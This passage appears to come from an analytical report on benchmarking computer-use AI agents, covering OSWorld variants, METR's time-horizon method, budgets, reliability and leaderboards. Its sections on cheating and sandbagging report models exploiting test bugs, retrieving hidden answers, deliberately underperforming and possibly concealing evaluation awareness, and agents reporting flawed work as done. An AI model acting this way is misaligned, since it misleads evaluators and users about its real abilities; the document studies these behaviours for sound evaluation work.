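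The researchers used these labels to choose a model judge, which then scored new runs. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% agreement from a second person. It was much less reliable at judging whether a single step made progress, with an F1 score of 74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for a person.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the lower score doesn't show that scoring the steps is stricter. OSWorld-Pro tasks need an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro, but with one run per model, a difference of about six tasks is too small to rank the two models.

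Agents with similar overall scores can differ in how many subgoals they complete. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of the tasks, almost the same as Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. If every task counts equally, Sol completed about 73% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus 5 about 41%. Sol typically missed two or three subgoals in a failed task, while Opus 5 missed more than half, so a developer would probably look for different faults in the two agents.

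Abhyankar and colleagues measured wasted steps over a whole run, but labeling each step also shows where the waste occurs. Sol took 4.9 steps for each subgoal it completed, and Claude Sonnet 5 took 9.9. On impossible subgoals, Opus 5 averaged 9.5 steps and Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions. The labels can also reveal a specific weakness. Only 41% of the steps in which Claude Opus 4.7 dragged or moved the pointer made progress, compared with 74% for Opus 4.8.

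However, scoring the steps can penalise an agent for taking a valid route that nobody planned for. Subgoals are less rigid than the recorded demonstrations that Yang and colleagues found to be a poor guide to success, since the agent can reach each subgoal in its own way. But OSWorld-Pro fixes their order. A step can count only towards the subgoal the agent was last working on or the next one, and the judge's instructions rule out returning to an earlier one. In the quarterly review, an agent might reasonably draft the slides before the report, or write all the content before formatting any of it. Under these rules, the judge can't match all of those steps to the right subgoals, even if the finished files are identical.

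Wang and colleagues limit this problem by leaving out tasks whose subgoals don't depend on each other. Some of the ordering in the remaining tasks still looks arbitrary, as it's hard to see why a title slide has to come after the report's table of contents.

The rule for checking is a more serious problem. A step that only verifies earlier work generally doesn't count as progress unless it changes what the agent does next, but the agent can't know beforehand whether it will find a mistake. A careful agent therefore looks less efficient than one that never checks its work, even though skipping the final check was a common reason for failure in OSWorld 2.0. The rule affects the measures of progress and efficiency more than the completion score. But if developers used these labels as rewards in training, which the researchers suggest as future work, agents might learn to stop checking.

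OSWorld 2.0 avoids both problems by scoring the final state regardless of the order in which the agent took its steps, but this loses most of the information about how the agent got there. That information is essential when an instruction restricts the method, or when the agent may have reached the right state by exploiting the test.

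## Running the test: budgets, repeated attempts and cheating

A model's score on the same tasks can vary widely depending on which harness testers use, how many steps or tokens they allow, how many attempts they give it and how they handle cheating. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours under one rule for cheating and more than 270 hours under another.

### How METR runs a test

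METR starts by getting access to the model and learning how it behaves. If the model's weights are public, METR has to find a company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data, because some of the test tasks are private.

The next step is *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, budget and harness. METR does this on a small "dev set" of tasks. It chooses a harness, sometimes a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex, and fixes problems that make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR then scores the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks, because tuning the harness on the scored tasks could overstate how well the agent does on others.

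The agent then makes its six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, each with a token and time limit. This should take about a day, but equipment breaks and some tasks need repairs, so METR often has to restart runs. METR then checks whether the agent had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR decides how to score them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

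METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, estimates a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness and less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex harness, though METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks in both. METR suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work. Moving to new testing software made much less difference on the enlarged 2026 task suite, where METR put o3's horizon at 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

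METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, because the way it had to access the model used more tokens per action. To check whether this was enough, METR plotted the time horizon against the tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. Gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped much. Some models' scores jumped just before the limit, when the harness reminded them to submit, so an agent can evidently have a working solution and still fail because it doesn't submit it.

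METR also read failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Removing these tasks raised the horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it involves looking for faults only in the tasks that agents fail.

### What more steps and more money buy

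*OSWorld 2.0* compares agents under different budgets and settings. The table covers runs limited to 500 steps. Each model used its highest reasoning effort, except MiniMax M3, which simply had reasoning switched on. In a *batched* run, the model can send several tool calls in one step. The last column divides the cost per task by the completion rate.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
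| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | $34 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | 150 | $26 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3, single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | 327 | $2 | $52 |

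A higher step limit helps only if the agent would otherwise run out of steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. With the 500-step limit, it averaged 95 steps, so it usually stopped well before the limit. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps with single actions, so a limit of 150 would have cut many of its runs short.

With batching, Opus 4.7 made almost twice as many tool calls in half as many steps. A 500-step limit therefore allows many more actions when an agent can batch them, and two benchmarks with the same limit may not be equally strict. Both Opus models completed more tasks with batching, at a slightly lower cost.

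More computation raises the partial score quickly at first. GPT-5.5 reached a partial score of 49.5% with about 37,000 output tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens and scored only 5.3 points higher. The researchers conclude that extra computation "buys partial credit, not completion". This fits GPT-5.5's results, since it earned almost half of the available credit but completed only 13% of the tasks. It fits the comparison with Opus 4.8 less well, because Opus 4.8's completion rate was 7.6 points higher, a larger gap than in the partial score. These are also different models, so the gap reflects their abilities as well as the amount of computation.

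Each additional completed task becomes expensive. Among the batched runs, Opus 4.8 cost $39 more per task than Opus 4.7 and completed two or three more of the 108 tasks (2.4 percentage points), or roughly $1,600 for each extra completion. MiniMax M3 was cheaper, but it probably completed mostly the easiest tasks, and a user would still have to find out which 5% of its results were right.

Cost also limits how thoroughly anyone can test. Running all 108 tasks once with Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800, and running them six times would cost about $47,000.

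### Succeeding once or every time

GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third, which limits how much repeated attempts can help.

Suppose each task in the remaining third has a 50% chance of success on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in six runs on a randomly chosen task is

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^6) = 66.1%

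and the chance of six successes is

1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^6 = 33.9%

If every task had a 50% chance instead, the results would be very different:

| | METR's thirds | 50% on every task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in six runs | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| Six successes in six runs | 33.9% | 1.6% |

Retrying is therefore less useful than you would expect from the average, since it can't help with tasks the agent always fails. But a user can also safely hand over many more tasks, provided they can tell which ones.

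Desktop tasks show a similar split. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. In a separate three runs per task, its average success rate was 57.6%. If its chance of success had been 57.6% on every task, it would have succeeded all ten times on only 0.4% of them.

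To measure reliability, they use a statistic called Pass^*k*, the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, the chance that three randomly chosen runs all succeeded is 56/120, or 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The similarly named Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it always flatters an inconsistent agent.

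The gap can be even wider on harder work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once but only 14 every time. On the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time.

Even a perfect record over six runs is weak evidence of high reliability. An agent with a 61% chance of completing a task would succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 would have to test it on each task far more often than METR does.

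Some of the inconsistency comes from the tests. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the checker required, and the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. GPT-5 had apparently been choosing between reasonable readings of vague requests, and the checker accepted only some of them. But the researchers used the checker's code to rewrite the instructions, so they may also have given away details that an ordinary clear instruction would leave out.

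Removing the randomness from the models' text generation made two smaller models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS, more reliable but a Qwen model less reliable. Small cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Feedback helped more. Without retries, Kimi 2.5 solved 35.7% of tasks in all three runs. That rose to 49.6% when it could retry up to five times after being told it had failed, and to 63.4% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong. The simulated user had access to the test's verdict, whereas a real user would first have to notice the mistake.

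### How precise is a score of 20.6%?

Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 comes from one run on each of 108 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger pool of similar work, the standard error is

√(0.206 × 0.794 / 108) ≈ 0.039

or about 4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 13% to 28%. The tasks aren't really a random sample, since a small team chose them, so the uncertainty about office work in general is larger.

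GPT-5.5's 13.0% is at the bottom edge of this interval, but that isn't enough to tell whether Opus 4.8 is better. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so the comparison depends on which ones each completed. Opus 4.8 completed about 22 and GPT-5.5 about 14. If Opus 4.8 completed all 14 of GPT-5.5's tasks plus eight more, two equally good agents would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If both completed only seven of the same tasks, Opus 4.8 would have 15 that GPT-5.5 missed, and GPT-5.5 would have seven that Opus 4.8 missed. Equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. Testers should therefore publish the result for each task as well as the total.

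A model's overall pass rate can also stay the same between runs even when many individual results change. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface, reports two runs of GPT-5 mini on the same 278 tasks. The model passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail, and as many went from fail to pass.

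Repeating tasks makes the total score only a little more precise. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) divides the variation in scores into real differences between tasks and randomness between runs. For METR's thirds, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.167 comes from differences between tasks and 0.083 from randomness. Six runs per task cut the random part to 0.014 but leave the part from task differences unchanged, so the standard error falls by only 15%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks. The main reason to repeat a task is to learn how reliably the agent completes it.

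Testers also have to decide which runs to count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a procedure that runs each task five times and excludes failures caused by the test setup, such as a crashed environment or an account that has run out of credit. This is reasonable, but one warning sign it uses for these failures is a run with no tool calls, which could also mean that the agent gave up immediately.

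### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR usually marks such runs as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this made a modest difference. Counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

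GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested for OpenAI in June 2026, cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same simple harness. Among other things, it obtained information about the expected answers that the testers had meant to hide. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
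| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's ability.

Each way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated has a problem. Counting it as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for locating the time horizon. The remaining tasks may also be unrepresentative if the agent cheats mainly when it's stuck.

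METR's usual rule is still the most sensible of the three for a headline number, because a customer whose agent cheats on the acceptance test hasn't received working software. The 11.3 hours is best read as a cautious estimate of what the agent will do without cheating under these test conditions. It may be well below what the agent could do if cheating were impossible.

METR believes the wording of the instructions and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate, like a score, applies to a particular setup. The best remedy is to close the loophole the model used and run the task again, but that takes time, and a stronger model may find another loophole.

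METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the summary before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions as a result. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

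Benchmarks also differ in what they count as cheating. *OSWorld 2.0* reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents extracted hidden data from an application in about 14% of the tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Some of these shortcuts may be as harmless as using a script instead of the mouse. Others resemble the hotel booking for which GPT-5.5 earned full marks by using internal commands. METR might well have scored that run as a failure.

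### When an agent does worse than it could

Poor elicitation can make an able model look weak. If METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only in Codex, it would have reported less than half the horizon it found in its own harness. Someone could always find a better setup, so a low score is weaker evidence about a model's limits than a fairly earned high score is about its abilities. To try to reduce this problem, METR asks developers for help. OpenAI said it had shared any technique known to improve the model drastically and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not independently verify these statements.

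A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by reading its written reasoning and comparing its results with the trend and with other benchmarks. It found none but describes its evidence as weak. The comparison with the trend could reveal only a large effect. The 95% interval for the model's horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so even if the model had halved its measured horizon, to 81 minutes, the result would still have been in that range.

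A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the same model, along with reasoning about the test environment, which makes the first explanation less likely. The drop in mentions can't establish that the model has learned to hide its awareness, although the news site Forkast states that it has.

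A model can recognise that it is being tested but misunderstand the test. Forkast also describes an Apollo test for sandbagging in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about what the test measured, and its strategy was ineffective. Such attempts could still distort a score. An agent that mistakes a test of ability for a test of caution, for example, might stop to ask permission and run out of steps. But testers can't assume that these attempts always lower the score.

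The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a December report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If they do cheat less, their time horizons will depend less on how testers treat suspicious runs. But testers can count only the cheating they detect. In June, METR warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether they had, METR would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a test before release doesn't provide.

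## What results on desktop tasks show

In the original OSWorld study of April 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and the students completed 72.36%. By July 2026, the best agent had reached 90.2%. But the two agents had different tools and budgets, and the tasks had changed.

### OSWorld scores since 2024

The OSWorld team checks submitted results on the repaired version of the benchmark and lists them in a public workbook, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces. One board covers models that work from the screen with mouse and keyboard, without an accessibility tree or a separate way to run code. The full board also includes systems built around a model. These systems may run code directly, use a second model for clicking, or attempt each task several times and keep one attempt.

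| Best score by | Screen and mouse only | With added tools or models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 (original tasks) | 5.8% (Gemini Pro Vision) | 12.2% (GPT-4 with accessibility tree) |
| July 2025 | 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 56.0% (Agent S2.5 with o3) |
| October 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 69.9% (Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts) |
| December 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.6% (Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts) |
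| April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 78.3% (OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| August 2026 | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) |

A system first outscored the students in December 2025, with ten attempts per task. Models with only a screen and mouse outscored them in April 2026. Augmented systems' lead over unaugmented models shrank from 12 points in July 2025 to 4 in August 2026, and an unaugmented model was briefly ahead in April 2026.

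In 2025, adding other components to a model could make up for a specific weakness. OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks by itself and 51.0% when it worked with Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding, which means locating the right spot on the screen. On many tasks, o3 evidently chose the right action but couldn't locate where to perform it.

Part of the rise since 2024 comes from larger step budgets. The original study allowed 15 steps, and most leading entries now have 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Even at 15 steps, the best screen-only score rose from 5.8% to 42.9% in about a year and a half.

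AI companies also publish their own figures, which R&D World (2026) collects from system cards and launch material. Anthropic reports 85.0% for Fable 5, one percentage point below the official result, and 83.4% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports 78.7% for GPT-5.5, which isn't on the official screen-only board. One point is fewer than four tasks, and most official entries come from a single run, so the company and official figures agree about as closely as can be expected.

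### What a high score means

Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark when the best scores were just under 70%. One reviewer sorted every task and another checked a random sample. Epoch AI concluded that a near-perfect score would mean an agent can do simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs on Linux. Most tasks need fewer than ten steps (clicks, keystrokes or text entries), and only about 12% need more than 20. One of the long tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and recording the results, takes 104 steps.

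Almost half of the tasks suit a command line (about 15%) or scripts (a further 30%). In one, the user asks the agent to use the terminal to force a frozen word processor to quit. Some models use the terminal or write scripts even when the harness gives them no code tool. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python spreadsheet packages for a task that asked for a table of contacts. An entry on the screen-only leaderboard may therefore involve a lot of scripting.

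Agents can't reach the latest scores with scripts alone, though. Suppose an agent passes all of the 45% of tasks that suit scripts and the 8% that are deliberately impossible, with no overlap between the two groups. To score 86%, it still has to gain 33 of the remaining 47 percentage points, which means completing about 70% of the tasks that really need the interface. By contrast, an agent could in principle have earned the July 2025 score of 43.9% without much skill on screen.

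About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one task, the user asks for cars on a rental site from the 10th to the 11th, but the checker also requires a pickup time of noon. In another, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, and the checker accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. Errors like these make a difference of a few points between high scores hard to interpret. They don't cap scores at exactly 90%, because they can cause bad work to pass as well as good work to fail.

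Many other instructions were borderline. For example, the two reviewers disagreed about whether a user's request to align "the first textbox" on three slides was clear enough to have one right answer. Agents may therefore score higher by guessing better what a task's author meant, which is useful in an assistant but isn't skill with a computer.

The test has also changed over time. The July 2025 repair altered most instructions, and the team had changed about another 10% by the time of the review. A further 10% of tasks depend on live websites. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from repairs that made tasks possible.

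The human baseline has similar problems. The students attempted the original tasks before the faults were fixed, and Epoch AI suspects that many of the slowest attempts came from people learning an unfamiliar program. An agent that scores 86% on the repaired version has scored higher than those students, but nobody has shown that it beats an experienced user on the same tasks.

### The same work through text and through a screen

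In R&D World's table, Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 83.4% on the desktop tasks in OSWorld. These similar scores don't mean that agents are equally good at both kinds of work, because command-line tasks can be much harder than two-minute desktop tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, tries to measure text-only and desktop work on one scale. METR took nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long their tasks take people. For OSWorld it had only each agent's overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's own software tasks. It then searched for the time horizon that would produce the observed score.

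As of March 2025, time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were about 50 times shorter than on software, science questions and maths contests, at roughly two minutes compared with 100. The desktop horizons were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. METR considers the OSWorld estimate very uncertain because it relies on one benchmark and an assumed slope.

METR suggested poor tooling as a cause, since inaccurate clicks accounted for most of the failures in the original OSWorld study. But it noted that agents' poor results on WebArena weakened this explanation, because agents there could choose elements from a page's text instead of aiming at pixels.

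The table uses later scores for a rough update. It applies METR's assumed slope of 0.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 and treats every task as having the median length. The OSWorld time includes METR's correction for tasks that people failed.

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median human time | 2.6 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Tasks completed | 83.4% | 20.6% |
| Log-odds of success | 1.61 | −1.35 |
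| Doublings from the median time | +2.7 | −2.2 |
| 50% time horizon | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |

The estimates from two benchmarks with very different tasks are nearly the same, though some of that agreement must be luck because the method is so crude. If they are about right, the desktop horizon grew tenfold between March 2025 and June 2026, doubling every four and a half months. Text-only horizons grew as well, so the gap has not clearly narrowed. METR's text-only estimate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, 36 times the desktop estimate, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is 16 times as long.

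The July 2026 audit *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found more failures of planning and of checking the result than failures to carry out an action or find the right place on the screen. Trouble with clicking is therefore no longer a good explanation for the gap between the two horizons. The tasks also differ in more than their interface. METR's tasks have clear instructions, while the facts needed for OSWorld 2.0 tasks are scattered across old records and late messages, which might also be hard for an agent that reads and writes only text.

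The cleanest comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes only the interface. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) does this with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In one condition, the agent sees only screenshots and can't open the files directly or read text from the page's code. In the other, it has the same instructions and files but edits the files with code. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

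GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% through the browser. With code, the top models scored two to three points higher at a third to a half of the cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra. For ordinary office files, working through the screen now makes strong agents much more expensive but only slightly less successful.

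Artificial Analysis examined the errors of seven models and found that five lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Those five lost points mostly by misreading the screen. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for most of the points that the leading models lost. Agents seldom noticed their errors. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations.

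### Where agents stopped on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 adds long chains of dependent steps. In June 2026, its results showed differences between models that had performed similarly on short tasks. The table gives each model's best completion rate in the study's main 500-step comparison.

| Model | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
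| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The last four models score within about three points of each other on OSWorld. Sonnet 4.6 scores lowest, yet it earned nearly twice as much partial credit on the long tasks as the other three. It also completed more tasks, but only nine against five, five and three, so the partial score is better evidence here.

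Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Each time band contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks, and each model had one run, so the true rate for the longest tasks could be a few per cent. Partial scores stayed fairly high on the long tasks because the agents still got much of the work right, but a longer task gives them more chances to get a required detail wrong.

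Task length explains only part of the difficulty. *OSWorld 2.0* also compares human working time with the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. These percentages are multiples of one ninth, so the group may be very small, and the average includes some weak models. Still, it makes sense that some short tasks are hard for agents. For example, a person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent works from a screenshot that is out of date by the time it clicks.

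The researchers tagged every task with the kinds of challenge it contains, such as following a tutorial or editing images. Agents scored lowest on four kinds:

- *Implicit-state inference*, in 43 tasks, requires a fact that the instruction leaves out.
- *Multi-item state tracking*, also in 43, requires keeping many records straight at once.
- *Conflict disambiguation*, in 39, requires deciding which of several contradictory sources is current.
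- *Dynamic environment*, in ten, involves messages that change the job while the agent is working.

In all four, the agent has to combine information from several screens and keep it up to date. Agents often kept this information only in their running reasoning, so a detail read early on could be lost by the time they needed it. A separate written list of requirements might help, although the study didn't test one.

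GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Opus 4.7 on tasks that require visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%). Opus 4.7 scored higher on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user (52.0% against 43.1%), but only six tasks are tagged this way.

Agents also spent little effort correcting themselves. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work took up less than 7% of any model's activity. The agents failed most of their tasks, so the low share probably doesn't mean that there was little to repair. They sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

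### The newest scores: completed tasks or partial credit?

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June, but many of the headline figures are partial scores. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, completed 28.25% of the tasks, or about 30 of 108, and had a partial score of 73.0%. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, wrongly reports the partial score as a "success rate" and says Sai could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human intervention.

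The figures below come mainly from Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, a third-party tracker that records the measure used for each result and who ran the test. A dash means the source gives no completion rate.

| Agent | Completed | Partial score | Version and tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, benchmark team |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
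| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks only, OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with changed tasks and grading, Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only, Anthropic |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Sai is six points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial credit but almost four points behind it on completed tasks. Most of the testers have a stake in the result. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own models, and Snorkel AI and Simular both helped create the benchmark.

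A single model's completion rate depends heavily on the version and settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run, but Vellum quotes 39.6% from Anthropic's table for the August release, and Snorkel AI's public leaderboard has shown 44.33%. This 13-point spread is larger than most of the gaps between rival models.

The newest result is Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% on a revised test, reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page lists 83.5% for Fable 5.1 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 5.6 and 6.9 points above the scores their developers had published earlier. The models hadn't changed, so the new test version and conditions probably add about six points. Fable 5.2's 5.8-point lead over Fable 5.1 on the same test is a better guide to its improvement.

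The completion rate behind that 89.3% could be almost anything from moderate to high. If *b* is the share of tasks completed and *m* is the average partial score on the others, then

0.893 = *b* + (1 − *b*)*m*

For Fable 5.1, *m* was about 0.62. With the same *m*, Fable 5.2 would have completed 72% of the tasks. If its unfinished tasks were closer to done, with *m* at 0.80, it would have completed only 47%. Both figures are far above June's 20.6%, but the difference between them matters a lot to a user who needs finished work.

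Using METR's assumed slope, the published completion rates of 32.0% and 41.7% correspond to time horizons of about 40 and 65 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for Opus 4.8. The 65-minute figure depends on Anthropic's changes to the tasks. Speed has improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a higher partial score.

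### Tests built around professional software

OSWorld 2.0 covers office work, research and media editing better than it covers specialist trades. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) starts from a US government list of occupations and contains over a thousand long tasks in 55 fields, assembled with more than 250 industry experts. All the tasks come from non-physical work and have results that a tester can verify. The pool keeps growing, so scores from different months may be based on different tasks.

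Averaged across common combinations of model and harness, including weak ones, less than 1% of runs fully passed the benchmark's hardest tier. In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* put the best result on the benchmark at 26.2%. OpenAI counted the benchmark among GPT-6 Astra's state-of-the-art results in September, so the record has presumably risen.

The exam is only partly a test of desktop control. Agents may use the screen, the command line, code, files and web services, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that graphical software is listed as the main tool for just 34% of the public tasks. A low score might reflect missing professional knowledge as easily as trouble using a graphical interface.

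*DeskCraft* (2026) focuses on desktop programs. It has 538 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with instructions in English and Chinese. Some tasks are interactive and require the agent to ask for missing details or change its plan when the user intervenes. The user's messages follow a script, which makes the test fair to every agent, but they vary less than messages from OSWorld 2.0's simulated user or a real user.

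The agents tested were far from reliable on the long and interactive tasks. They often left workflows incomplete, replanned badly after an interruption and failed to ask when they should have. Allowing more steps turned only a few failed runs into successes, much as a larger budget barely helped GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0. Both professional benchmarks date from June 2026, and scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen considerably since then. The professional benchmarks' results are therefore better evidence of which kinds of work are hard than of how well the newest agents perform.

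### Is a script a fair way to finish the job?

The same desktop test can measure quite different skills, depending on how an agent works. In the June study, GPT-5.5 used code, file operations and programming interfaces for 78% of its activity on OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.7 used these methods for about 37% of its activity and the graphical interface for another 37%.

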